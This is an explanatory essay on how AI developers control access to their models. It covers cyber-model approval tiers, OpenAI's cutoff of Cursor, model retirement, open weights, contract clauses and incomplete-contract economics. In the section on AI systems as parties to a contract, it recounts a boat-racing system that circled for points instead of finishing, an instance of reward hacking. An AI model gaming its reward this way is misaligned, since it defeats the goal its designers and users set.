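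The benchmark tests attacks, so it exaggerates the loss for a team that mostly reads security alerts and installs fixes, since the team can do much of that work with the general models. The loss is real for someone who has to prove that a flaw is dangerous before a busy manager will pay to fix it. That person would probably need Red approval from OpenAI, which lists writing proof-of-concept attacks as work for Red, and individuals can't apply for that tier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Users with only Blue approval can't use it, though they get fewer refusals from some of the general models.

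People without access to a model can still benefit when others have it. If a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in its product and fixes it, all the product's users are safer. The partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because the count comes from a survey of only some partners. But finding a vulnerability protects nobody until someone repairs it. Ji pointed out that operators of critical infrastructure find repairs very difficult, and she said it was an open question how much organisations with fewer resources would benefit.

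OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. This could make a real difference to a small water company with one IT employee if OpenAI selects it.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found that many defenders had run into high refusal rates from all the leading models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, reports that some researchers say Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

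Unapproved defenders and attackers can download the same open models, and both go without whatever advantage the best restricted model has over the best open one. Equal tools favour the attacker, who needs to find only one hole, while the defender has to find all of them first, so the researchers have a point. But if OpenAI loosened Blue's requirements, any criminal with a convincing application would also get the better model. Which effect is larger depends on how well the reviewers can tell defenders from attackers, and neither company has published its error rate.

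### The end of Cursor's access

Cursor is a popular program for writing code, and its users can choose among AI models from several developers. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August, according to the reporters Shah and Kalia. On August 28 OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI's models and proposed a shutoff date of November 12. It also ruled out supplying Cursor with future models, including Astra.

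OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that OpenAI cancelled its contract with Cursor because of the new owner. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. OpenAI says that Twitter broke its contract after Musk bought it, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms, so OpenAI couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect them. It doesn't accuse Cursor of breaking any rule, and it praises Cursor's team, with whom it had worked for nearly four years.

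Past violations are a fair reason to distrust a customer, but OpenAI also sells a rival coding tool, Codex, and its new customer would have been a company that trains competing models. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, concludes that the decision strengthens Codex and makes access to models a competitive weapon. It also notes that developers can still use OpenAI's models inside Cursor if they bring their own access keys, which suggests that OpenAI does not consider the program itself dangerous. The arrangement fits OpenAI's stated worry about SpaceX as the contracting party, because a developer with a key has a direct contract with OpenAI, which can cut off that one person. Distrust and competition may both have been real motives, and nothing in the contract required OpenAI to say how much each one counted.

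OpenAI acknowledged that developers who relied on its models in Cursor were the people most affected. None of them had a say in the sale or the cancellation. The notice period was 76 days, the longest the contract provided for. A programmer can switch models in a menu in seconds, but a company that has tuned months of automated work to one model's behavior may need most of the 76 days to test another.

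In June 2025 the coding company Windsurf said that Anthropic had cut most of its direct access to Claude models with less than five days' notice. At the time, the press was reporting that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a founder of Anthropic and its safety officer, said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. The purchase never went through, but the cut had already disrupted access to Claude for Windsurf's customers.

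### When a model retires

Developers withdraw most models because newer ones are better or cheaper to run. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on February 1, 2027, and tells customers to move to the most capable cyber model available to them. For some customers, which model is available depends on OpenAI's approval.

A replacement model can be better on average and still worse for a particular user. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users protested, some because they had built working routines around the old model and some because they had grown attached to its manner. OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. The protest delayed the retirement by about six months, in part because many users complained loudly and OpenAI could easily switch the model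 back on.

Anthropic has promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. In November 2025 it also committed to preserving the weights of its public models for as long as the company exists. That commitment doesn't oblige Anthropic to let anyone use the preserved models, so a customer who needs last year's version for an audit can get it only if the company chooses to help. Customers who expect to lose access to a model may also build less on it.

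### Open weights can't be recalled

In January 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K2.5. Two months later, Cursor acknowledged that it had built its own coding model, Composer 2, on them. Having the weights gave Cursor a kind of security that its contract with OpenAI never did. If Moonshot objected to SpaceX, it could refuse to sell the company hosted access or future models, but it could not disable the existing copy.

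Moonshot kept a few legal rights. Its licence requires very large commercial products to display the model's name prominently, and Moonshot could sue a company that ignored this. A lawsuit is useful against a firm that can be found and made to pay, but not against a fraudster who downloaded the model anonymously and never intended to display its name.

Publishing a model's weights also leaves the developer with less control over the consequences than any hosted release does. Suppose researchers discover in 2028 that a little extra training turns an old open model into an excellent tool for breaking into hospital networks. The developer of a hosted model could block the behaviour that afternoon. Moonshot could only publish a corrected version of the model it released in January 2026. Careful users would install it, but criminals could keep using the original for as long as anyone had a copy.

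The licence is a lightly modified version of the MIT licence, which software developers have used for decades. It offers the model "as is", without warranty, and excludes all liability for the developer. The exchange between Moonshot and its users is fairly even, since Moonshot gives up control of the model and users give up their claims against Moonshot. The hospital's patients aren't part of that exchange and get neither control of the model nor a claim under the licence.

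### The standard contract, clause by clause

Customers of a hosted model usually accept the developer's standard terms. In 2025, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's business terms had much in common. In the table, a warranty is a promise about how the product will perform. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's costs when an outsider makes a claim against that side.

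| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | If it reasonably believes that the customer is breaking the rules, that the service is at risk, or that supplying it has become illegal or much more expensive | To obey the law, to prevent a credible risk of harm or liability, or after serious or repeated violations | Developer | Customer, for the interruption |
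| Change or retirement of a model | At least 60 days' notice for public models | Notice of a shutdown date | Developer | Customer, for testing and rebuilding |
| Warranty | Service "as is"; the customer judges whether outputs suit its purpose | Service will match its documentation; no promise that outputs are accurate | Customer, on whether to rely on an output | Customer, for most errors |
| Damages cap | Fees from the previous 12 months; no lost profits | Much the same | Developer, which drafts the terms | Developer up to the cap, customer beyond it |
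| Developer's indemnity | Intellectual property claims over paid use and outputs | Intellectual property claims over the service | Developer, on how it trains the model | Developer |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims over the customer's inputs and forbidden uses | Also claims over the applications it builds | Customer, on how it uses the model | Customer |
| Use restrictions | No competing models, no reverse engineering, and a long usage policy | Much the same | Developer | Customer, in business it can't do |

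The cap matters most when something goes badly wrong. Suppose the hospital that used a model to sort referral letters paid the developer $60,000 a year, and the man with the numb legs sues the hospital and wins $3 million. The hospital can recover at most $60,000, or 2%, from the developer, and only if it shows that the developer broke the contract. That would be hard, because the developer never promised that the model would rank letters correctly.

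The patient signed nothing, so the cap doesn't limit what he could claim from the developer, if a court accepted such a claim. But if he sued OpenAI and won, OpenAI could seek reimbursement from the hospital under the indemnity for customers' applications. The hospital might therefore end up paying whether he sued it or OpenAI. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower, so a hospital that had followed all the rules would be more likely to avoid reimbursing Anthropic.

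Intellectual property claims are the one large risk that both developers agreed to take on. They decide what to train on, and a customer has no way to check whether a novelist's book is in the data, so it makes sense for the developer to pay if the novelist sues. Competition was probably also a motive. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all announced promises of this kind between September and December 2023, when business customers were worried about copyright suits and could still choose between suppliers. This suggests that standard terms can improve when customers care about the same problem and developers compete to solve it. Patients and other outsiders don't choose the supplier, so they can't press for better terms in the same way.

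The use restrictions also affect which businesses can exist. Under Anthropic's cyber programme, a security firm whose own staff use Claude for clients needs a separate approval for that service. Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications from firms that want to sell products in which clients instruct the model themselves. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak access in products for outside customers and refers firms that want to offer them to a partner programme. These rules make misuse easier to trace, because the developer knows who gave the model each instruction. They also let Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell their own security tools, decide which security companies may build on the best models.

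### Why the terms look like this, and who gets better ones

A developer would defend most of these clauses on practical grounds. If it discovers that a gang is using its model to empty bank accounts, it can't wait 30 days to suspend the gang's access. It also knows more than any customer about how the model behaves, because it sees the model's failures across all its customers. A hospital that insisted on keeping an old version might be keeping a fault that the developer has already found elsewhere.

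Negotiating individual terms would also be expensive. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had more than 300,000 business customers. If each contract took ten hours of legal work at $400 an hour, negotiations would cost $4,000 per customer, or $1.2 billion in total. Many of those customers spend less than $4,000 a year. Cost is also an argument for the liability cap. A customer who pays $50 a month could put the model in charge of a $10 million stock order without the developer knowing. Without a cap, the developer would have to charge everyone for that risk, including people who only want help with their emails.

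These arguments support fast suspension, standard forms and some limit. They don't explain why the limit is one year's fees and not three, or why a customer who has done nothing wrong should pay the whole cost of moving when the developer retires a model early. The customers' complaint is strongest where a developer could improve its standard form without negotiating with anyone or helping criminals, for example by adding a minimum lifetime for each model.

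Large customers can ask for more than the standard terms. OpenAI says it typically uses custom contracts with partners the size of SpaceX. Anthropic requires members of its cyber programme to let it retain their data so it can monitor for misuse, but it excuses organisations that already have an exemption for its strongest models. A custom contract can also favour the developer. Cursor's gave the developer the right to cancel after a change of owner.

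Microsoft has probably secured the best terms. Under an October 2025 agreement, it holds rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, so a dispute between the companies wouldn't end its access in 76 days. It got these terms as an early investor that had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI and owned about 27% of the restructured company.

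## Who should hold control when contracts cannot cover everything?

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI protects it in more situations than Cursor's did, but even a custom contract covers only what the lawyers thought of. In 1983 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart began to ask why a firm would buy another firm when the two could sign a contract instead, as Hart recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2016). They concluded that the buyer is paying for residual control rights, which are the rights to decide whatever the contract doesn't cover. Hart later extended the idea with John Moore, and economists call it the property-rights theory of the firm.

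*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) gives the example of a publisher that orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. The publisher later learns that a second print run would be profitable, but the contract doesn't cover it. Because the printer owns the press, it decides whether to do the second run. It will probably agree, since both can make money, but it can charge more than if the publisher owned the press.

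*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) defines ownership solely as the power to keep others from using an asset. A developer that hosts a model has this power over it. The owner of a firm can dismiss one worker and keep the others, but a customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. If a hospital dislikes how one of the developer's engineers retrained its letter-sorting model, it can't replace the engineer. It can only leave the developer and lose the model.

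Control in this sense is separate from profit. Hart and Moore point out that a firm can buy part of another firm's profits by contract, and needs ownership only if it also wants control. Amazon and Google's non-voting shares in Anthropic give them this kind of claim on its profits.

### Why people invest less when someone else has control

The theory follows two parties through four steps.

1. They sign a contract that settles who controls which assets. It settles little else, because the later decisions are too complicated to describe in advance.
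2. Each party spends money or effort on the relationship. A court couldn't check how well it did this, so the contract can't require it.
3. The situation becomes clear. The parties can now describe the decision they face, and they bargain over it.
4. They carry out the deal. If the talks had failed, each would have had to make do with the assets under its own control.

The trouble starts at step 2 because both parties expect that at step 3, once they have spent their money, each can demand a share of what the other's money produced. Economists call this hold-up. Moore's *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986* explains that if the parties split the gains from a deal equally, one takes fifty cents of every dollar the other adds. A good fallback reduces the loss, because someone who could walk away with most of what he built doesn't have to share that part.

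Let x be the amount a party invests, u(x) the value this adds if there is a deal, and v(x) the value the party could keep without one. The party receives v(x) plus half of the rest, which is v(x) + ½[u(x) − v(x)], or ½u(x) + ½v(x). It therefore invests until one more dollar raises ½u + ½v by a dollar. The two parties together would do best if it invested until one more dollar raised u by a dollar. Since an extra dollar usually adds less to v than to u, the party invests too little.

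Controlling an asset improves a party's fallback if the parties fail to agree, so that party invests more, but it also weakens the other party's fallback. Moore credits the economist Bengt Holmström with comparing assets to bargaining chips. Everyone would invest more if they had more chips, but the number of chips is fixed.

### An example with a developer and a water company

A water company and an AI developer plan to adapt a model to find faults in the software that runs the company's pumps. The water company can have its engineers sort through years of fault records, which costs $30,000 and adds $50,000 to the value of the finished model. The developer can study the model's mistakes and retrain it, which costs $40,000 and adds $70,000. The contract settles only who will control the model.

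If the talks fail, the side without control keeps nothing. If the developer has control, it can sell the model to other water companies and keep 50 of its 70. If the water company has control, it can run the model on its own pumps and keep 40 of its 50.

Under developer control, the developer gets its fallback of 50 plus half of the remaining 20, for a total of 60. Its investment costs 40, so it invests. The water company has no fallback and would get only 25, half of the 50 its investment would add. That investment would cost 30, so the company leaves its fault records unused. The two parties together gain 70 − 40 = 30.

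Under customer control, the water company gets 40 plus half of the remaining 10. That makes 45 for an outlay of 30, so it invests. The developer would get only 35 for an outlay of 40, so it does only the minimum. The joint gain is 50 − 30 = 20.

The developer should have control because its investment is worth more. This is still far from ideal, since the two parties would gain 50 together if both invested. Requiring both signatures for any use of the model would make things worse. Neither party could then keep anything if the talks failed, so their returns would be 35 and 25, and neither would invest.

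Grossman and Hart found that when one firm hardly cares about the decisions a contract leaves open, the other firm should have control, and the result is then close to ideal. For example, a developer that sells a thousand licences may not care how one customer words the warning on its screen, so the customer may as well decide.

Hart and Moore showed that control should sometimes go to a person who invests nothing. In their example, a chef on a yacht can spend 100 learning a cuisine worth 240 to a tycoon, who is the only possible customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the agreement of both the skipper and the tycoon. He expects only a third of the 240, or 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper can be replaced, so the chef splits the 240 with the tycoon alone. He gets 120 and learns the cuisine. If the skipper can also spend 100 studying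 the local islands to add another 240, the tycoon is the only owner under whom both the chef and the skipper invest.

A software company that can reach a model only through one particular cloud provider is in the chef's position. It has to reach agreement with both the cloud provider and the customer, and each will want a share of whatever it builds. Hart and Moore also concluded that the same party should own assets that are useless apart, such as the yacht's galley and hull. A model's weights and the only machines able to run them would be a similar pair.

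### The people who aren't at the table

So far the example has left out the people who drink the water. A model that finds faults in pump software can also help someone exploit them. If the developer has control, it sells the model widely, and the expected harm to outsiders is 25. If the water company has control, it uses the model only on its own pumps, and the expected harm is 5.

| | Developer has control | Water company has control |
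|---|---|---|
| Developer's return on spending 40 | 60 | 35 |
| Water company's return on spending 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Who invests | Developer | Water company |
| Joint gain of the two | 30 | 20 |
| Expected harm to outsiders | 25 | 5 |
| Gain after subtracting harm | 5 | 15 |

Counting the harm to outsiders reverses the ranking, but the two parties would still choose developer control. The developer would be left with 20 and the water company with 10, compared with 5 and 15 under customer control. The developer gains 15 from having control and the water company loses 5 by giving it up, so any payment from the developer between 5 and 15 leaves both better off. Outsiders would lose 20 from the change, so they would pay up to that much to keep the model with the water company. That is more than the 10 the two parties gain together, but the outsiders are not part of the negotiation.

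Putting the water company in control also protects outsiders less than the table suggests. The table's figures hold only if the company keeps the model to itself, but in the theory the parties bargain again later. The developer could then offer the company money for permission to sell the model everywhere. If a broad release earned the two of them even slightly more, they would agree to it. The expected harm would then be 25 under customer control too, and the total would fall to about −5. Outsiders are safe only if whoever has control is unwilling or unable to sell that permission.

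### Control that moves, and control on paper

Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992), showed that control can shift between parties. They studied an entrepreneur with no money of her own and an investor who funds her. She cares about the project for its own sake and he cares about the return, so each would make some bad decisions if left in charge permanently. The contract can't list those decisions, but it can name a signal that both sides can see, such as earnings. She runs the firm unless the signal is poor, in which case he takes over. An ordinary loan works much like this, because the lender gains power over the firm only if the borrower defaults.

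The same device would help the people who drink the water. Suppose the whole danger comes from a one-in-five chance that the model is good at writing attacks. If it is, a broad release would cause harm of 125 and narrow use would cause harm of 25, which gives the same averages as before. The contract puts the developer in control unless an independent test finds this ability, in which case the water company takes over. The developer's average return is 55, so it still invests. The water company's average return is 29, so it still doesn't invest. The joint gain stays at 30 and the expected harm drops to 5, leaving a total of 25, which is better than either fixed arrangement. This works only if the test detects the ability and a rule stops the water company from selling control back to the developer.

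Some contracts already include rights that take effect when a specified event occurs. OpenAI gained the right to cancel when SpaceX bought Cursor, but this protected OpenAI, not the public.

A person can also have the right to decide without being able to use it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Aghion and Jean Tirole called the right to decide formal authority and the effective power to decide real authority. Real authority belongs to whoever has the information. A hospital has formal authority over whether to use a model for its letters, but if only the developer knows how often the model misses an urgent letter, the hospital will mostly do what the developer recommends. Anthropic's trustees have the same difficulty when only the company's staff have tested a release.

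Aghion and Tirole found a drawback to the obvious remedy of informing whoever has formal authority. Subordinates who expect a well-informed boss to overrule them have less reason to find things out. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain, a boss can sometimes get more work out of people by staying ignorant, because her ignorance makes her promise not to interfere believable. This is poor advice for the overseers of a dangerous model, though it may suit a sales manager, because the model company's staff will mostly investigate what the company wants to know.

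### Cheaper service and public goods

Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny asked in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997) when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a contractor. In their model, whoever manages the service can look for ways to improve it and ways to make it cheaper, and some of the savings damage quality in ways the contract can't rule out. A private contractor keeps what it saves, so it looks hard for savings. A public employee would need permission to change anything and would keep little of the benefit, so she looks less hard for both savings and improvements. They concluded that governments should avoid contractors where cost-cutting can do a lot of unseen damage and new ideas matter less. Their main example was prisons, where a contractor can save money by hiring less experienced guards.

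The developer that replaced the hospital's model with a cheaper version did what the theory predicts. If the new version saved the developer $10,000 a year and cost the hospital and its patients $15,000 in missed cases, the developer would still gain as long as the hospital didn't notice and leave. The theory also supports leaving control with developers, because they have improved their models very quickly and a public agency might not have. It would help to know for each service whether the improvements or the hidden savings matter more, but the savings are hard to measure because the developer has good reason to hide them.

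In *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods* (2001), Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak consider parties that produce a public good together, such as a government and a charity that build a school. Both care about the pupils, so if they fall out and the government owns the building, the charity still benefits from whatever teaching goes on. Unlike a party that loses control in the pumps case, the charity doesn't lose everything. Besley and Ghatak found that the party that values the school most should own it, even if the other party's investment matters more.

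Tests for dangerous abilities are somewhat like this. A developer and a public health agency might design a test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, with the developer doing most of the work. By Grossman and Hart's reasoning, the developer should own the test, but by Besley and Ghatak's, the agency should own it if the agency cares more about preventing an epidemic. Ownership would matter in practice because an owner who dislikes the results can stop running the test. Besley and Ghatak's rule is hard to apply, though, because no one can directly observe how much each party cares, and both will claim to care a great deal.

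### The AI system as the party to the contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the theory to the relationship between a designer and an AI system. The designer trains the system with a reward function, a rule that awards points for behaviour. This rule has gaps for the same reasons contracts do. OpenAI once rewarded a system for collecting points in a boat-racing game, and the system steered in circles around the targets without finishing the race.

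When the agent's unspecified decisions matter most, the property-rights answer is to "sell the firm to the agent", so that the agent bears all the consequences. An AI system can't buy a firm, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say the nearest equivalent is to reward it for much broader results than the immediate task. They suggest that a designer could reward a social network's photo-labelling system for the network's growth, its advertising revenue, or the absence of bad publicity. They think Google probably suffered on all such measures when its photo software labelled Black people as gorillas.

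This would teach a system to avoid mistakes that annoy customers, employees and investors, but it would do little for people whose injuries cost the company nothing. In the pump example, a system that shared all the developer's interests would choose the broad release, as the developer does.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield put more hope in the legal and social rules around a contract than in its terms. If someone pays a worker for each box she carries across a room and a vase turns up in her path, she walks around it. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she knows that courts and custom would hold her responsible for breaking one. A robot rewarded for moving boxes and not penalized for breaking vases would knock it over. They conjecture that designers will have to build systems that can work out what such outside rules require in a new situation.

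People sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. Similarly, a designer can release a system now or wait for better information about what to reward. Releasing early is less risky if the designer can still correct the system afterwards, as one who hosts it can.

### Who may send an AI agent into an account?

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) is a more recent application, in which the AI company is the one that needs permission. It considers AI agents, software that carries out tasks for a user, such as comparing products and placing an order from inside her shopping account. The user may do these things by hand, and the contested decision is whether she may have software do them for her. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in a dispute over this.

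Zhang and Xu compare three ways to assign control. Under platform control, Amazon may refuse any agent. Under user control, the customer may send any agent she likes. Under certified delegation, the platform must admit an agent that meets a published standard for security, privacy and record-keeping, and may refuse one that doesn't.

In Zhang and Xu's model, the user, the agent's provider and the platform each invest first and bargain later. Each receives its Shapley value, the average of what it adds to every possible grouping of the parties. Under platform control, the user and the provider can achieve nothing without the platform's consent, so they bargain from a weak position and invest little. User control gives them a fallback, and each receives an extra sixth of its value. Zhang and Xu then ran the model with illustrative numbers, not estimates from any real platform.

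| | Provider's investment | Total welfare | Shortfall from the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 1.89 | 10.90 | None |
| Platform control | 1.01 | 8.78 | 19.5% |
| User control | 1.08 | 8.99 | 17.5% |
| Certified delegation | 1.96 | 9.86 | 9.5% |

Certification does best here, but hardly any of the benefit comes from safety. Moving from platform control to certification raises welfare by 1.08, and only about 0.02 of that, or 2%, comes from lower expected harm. Nearly all the rest comes from more productive agents, because the model uses a single number for both an agent's usefulness and its safety. A provider that has to raise this number to pass the test therefore also builds a more useful product. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that the model can't separate the two. In reality, a company may have to choose between spending on new features and spending on security.

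The model also subtracts the expected harm to people outside the bargain from the sum that the three parties divide, so the provider bears a third of that harm whether or not anyone sues it. Even with this assumption, which favors outsiders, the provider would not voluntarily meet the best standard, and Zhang and Xu suggest fees or subsidies to persuade it.

Their idea could also apply to restricted models. A security firm that met a published standard would have a right to use the model, and the developer could not refuse. Zhang and Xu warn that certification can shut out competitors if the platform runs it without outside review. They therefore want applicants to have reasons for refusals and a right of appeal, which the developers' own cyber programmes mostly lack.

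### What the theory takes for granted

The theory requires that everyone affected can take part in the bargaining and that the parties can freely pay one another. The developer could compensate the water company for giving up control only because it had the cash and because money could make up for what the water company lost. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that selling a project to an agent works perfectly only if the agent isn't short of money. No developer could afford to pay for all the harm from a catastrophe, and money could not make up for some of the victims' losses.

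Moore reports a finding by David de Meza and Ben Lockwood that a different kind of bargaining can radically change the predictions. Suppose the two parties split everything equally, and a party's fallback matters only if it is worth more than half. In the pump example under developer control, the water company would now want to invest whenever the developer did. But once the water company invested, the developer would do better by saving its 40 and taking half of the water company's 50. The water company would then stop investing too, and the developer would want to start again. No pair of choices is stable, so the result of 30 against 20 no longer holds.

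Holmström argued in *The Firm as a Subeconomy* (1999) that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. At an AI developer, the company owns the weights, but engineers who may own little of the company do much of the investing.

### Are contracts really incomplete?

The most damaging criticism came from Eric Maskin and Tirole (1999), who argued in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that people can write a good contract without describing future events, as long as they know what they might gain or lose and with what probability. The water company and the developer can't name the fault that their model will discover in 2028, but they may know that a broad release will be worth a lot in some cases and little in others. They can write the contract in terms of those values and, when the time comes, describe the real options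 to an arbitrator under rules that penalize lying. If the rules work, this contract achieves as much as one that listed every event, and it no longer matters much who owns what.

Hart's side couldn't easily reply that such forecasts are impossible, because their own models depend on them. The developer spends 40 on retraining only because it expects to get 60 back. Tirole described a tension between assuming that people are rational and that contracts are costly to write (*Incomplete Contracts*, 1999). Someone who can calculate the value of every future bargain ought to be able to write those values into a contract.

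The criticism holds very generally if the parties can commit not to renegotiate, and Maskin and Tirole found that it still holds with renegotiation if the parties dislike risk. They also gave examples in which their assumptions fail. Renegotiation is a problem because a penalty for lying may hurt both sides. Once someone has lied, both may prefer to cancel the penalty, so it does little to deter a person who expects this.

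Hart and Moore replied with *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), which presented a model meant to make the theory rigorous. In the model, the parties can't rule out renegotiation, and as the number of things they might want to trade grows, even the best contract achieves hardly more than having none. This was a reasonable answer, since courts seldom stop two willing parties from changing their agreement. But Hart did not stay satisfied with the theory. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor quoted in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *An Intellectual Contract Honored*, wrote that Hart at 60 "had the intellectual courage to admit defeat". According to a VoxEU column, nearly all of Hart's recent work leaves residual control rights aside. Moore wrote in 2014 that economists still had no watertight explanation of why contracts are incomplete.

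Hart and Moore instead treated a contract as a reference point that shapes what each side feels entitled to. Someone who gets less than he thinks the contract promised may still obey its terms, but he stops doing the helpful things that no court could make him do. A hospital that feels cheated when a developer withdraws a model early might keep paying its bills but stop reporting the errors it finds in the next model. The developer and every other hospital using that model would then know less about it.

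Both sides of the 1999 dispute assumed that the parties could put probabilities on what they might gain or lose. Developers releasing a new kind of model often can't do this with any confidence, especially for rare disasters. That makes the kind of contract Maskin and Tirole described hard to write. It also makes Grossman and Hart's advice hard to follow, because nobody can say with confidence whether the harm in the last rows of the table is 25 or 2,500.

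## Where do a developer's interests part from those of users and the public?

Even when nobody can say with confidence how much harm a model might do, its developer has to decide whether to release it. One way to see where its interests differ from other people's is to write down what each side would compare. Let G be the developer's gain from the release, p the chance that the model causes a serious harm, H the size of that harm in money, and s the share of it that the developer would bear through lawsuits, lost customers or a lower share price. A developer that considers only its own interests releases the model if

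G > p · s · H

The public as a whole gains S, which includes G along with everything that users and other people gain, and it bears all of the harm. A release benefits people taken together if

S > p · H

### Two ways to get a release wrong

Suppose a model has a 2% chance (p) of causing $500 billion in harm (H), and its developer bears 10% of any harm (s). The expected harm is then $10 billion, of which the developer bears $1 billion. The two models below differ only in what people gain from them.

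| In billions of dollars | A risky model | A valuable model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's gain (G) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Total gain (S) | 6 | 15 |
| Developer's expected loss (p · s · H) | 1 | 1 |
| Total expected harm (p · H) | 10 | 10 |
| Developer's choice | Release | Hold back |
| Best choice for people taken together | Hold back | Release |
| Average cost of the wrong choice | 4 | 5 |

The developer releases the risky model because it expects to gain $2 billion and lose $1 billion. The public would refuse that model because it would bring $6 billion in benefits and $10 billion in harm. The developer holds back the valuable model, which the public would want, because it expects to gain only $0.5 billion and lose $1 billion. The valuable model might help small hospitals recognise rare diseases, but those hospitals can't pay much, so nearly all of the $15 billion in benefits would go to patients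 and very little to the developer.

Users' interests don't always match the public's. People other than the developer gain $4 billion from the risky model and bear $9 billion of expected harm. If users get the whole $4 billion and bear $2 billion of the harm, both they and the developer gain overall, while people who don't use the model bear the other $7 billion. Customers can make a developer fix faults that annoy them, but in this case they would have no reason to oppose the release.

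The developer and the public also disagree about how safe a model has to be. The developer would release the risky model if the chance of harm were below 4%, while the public would want it below 1.2%. For the valuable model, the developer would insist on a chance below 1%, while the public would accept up to 3%.

They would always agree if s equaled G/S, meaning the developer bore the same share of the harm as of the gain. That share is a third for the risky model and a thirtieth for the valuable one. So it isn't enough to say that developers should bear more of the harm. If s were 100%, this developer would refuse both models, including the one people need.

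The inequalities leave out a lot. They treat a 2% chance of losing $500 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $10 billion, though many people would pay more than that to avoid a catastrophe. They use a single s, though a company can't lose more than it owns, so its share of the harm shrinks once the harm gets large enough. They also assume everyone agrees on p.

### Competitors raise the developer's gain more than the public's

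A developer's gain from releasing a model depends on what would happen if it didn't. Suppose the developer of the risky model could spend three more months on testing and repairs, lowering the chance of harm from 2% to 1%. This would save the public an expected $5 billion and the developer an expected $0.5 billion. If no competitor has a similar model, most customers wait and the delay costs the developer $0.3 billion, so it runs the tests. If a competitor has a model ready, some customers sign with the competitor and the delay costs the developer $1.5 billion, so it skips the tests.

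Most of the extra $1.2 billion is not a loss to the public, because customers who switch still get a model and the competitor gets their money. Rivalry can therefore raise G a lot while S stays about the same, which widens the gap. Rivalry can also raise S by leading competitors to cut prices and improve their models, but those benefits don't require anyone to skip three months of testing.

The argument for dropping Anthropic's promise to pause also applies here: one developer's restraint achieves little if the competitor carries on. But the competitor can make the same argument. If both waited to run the tests, neither would lose customers to the other, and each would give up $0.3 billion to save $0.5 billion. But each would then be tempted to release early and take the other's customers, so both skip the tests unless they have some way to enforce an agreement to wait.

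In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic writes that a company can choose safety over speed on its own when the two conflict. But it thinks measures against a race across the whole field need coordination between government and industry that outsiders can verify. The example supports this, because a developer with good information about its own model still made the wrong choice once it had a competitor.

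### Careful developers can be too optimistic

In practice each developer makes its own estimate of p. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) considered groups in which any member can act alone and every member wants what is best for everyone. Such a group will act too often, because the most optimistic member effectively decides.

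Suppose five developers could each release the risky model, and each cares about the public as much as about itself. Each would release it only if it estimated the chance of harm at below 1.2%. The true chance is 2%, and each developer has a 10% chance of estimating it at below 1.2%. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases the model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With twenty developers, it would be 88%. Raising s wouldn't help, because these developers already count all of the harm.

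Real developers read the same research and use similar tests, so their mistakes overlap. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance would stay at 10%. The problem is worst with open weights, because one optimistic developer can make a release that can't be undone. Conversely, if any one of five parties could block a release, the most pessimistic would decide, and too many valuable models would go unreleased.

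Developers' risk estimates are also likely to be too low because developers can only count the problems they know about, and the ones they haven't found nearly always make the true risk higher. Anthropic discovered in 2026 that conversations with its models on platforms for human feedback had run without the filters against biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company then corrected its February assessment of the risk its models had posed, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it also concluded that similar undiscovered problems were now more likely.

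The February figure was too low because nobody had thought of those platforms as a source of risk, and even complete good faith would not have fixed that. One correction doesn't prove that a company is biased, and a company that never corrected its estimates would be more worrying.

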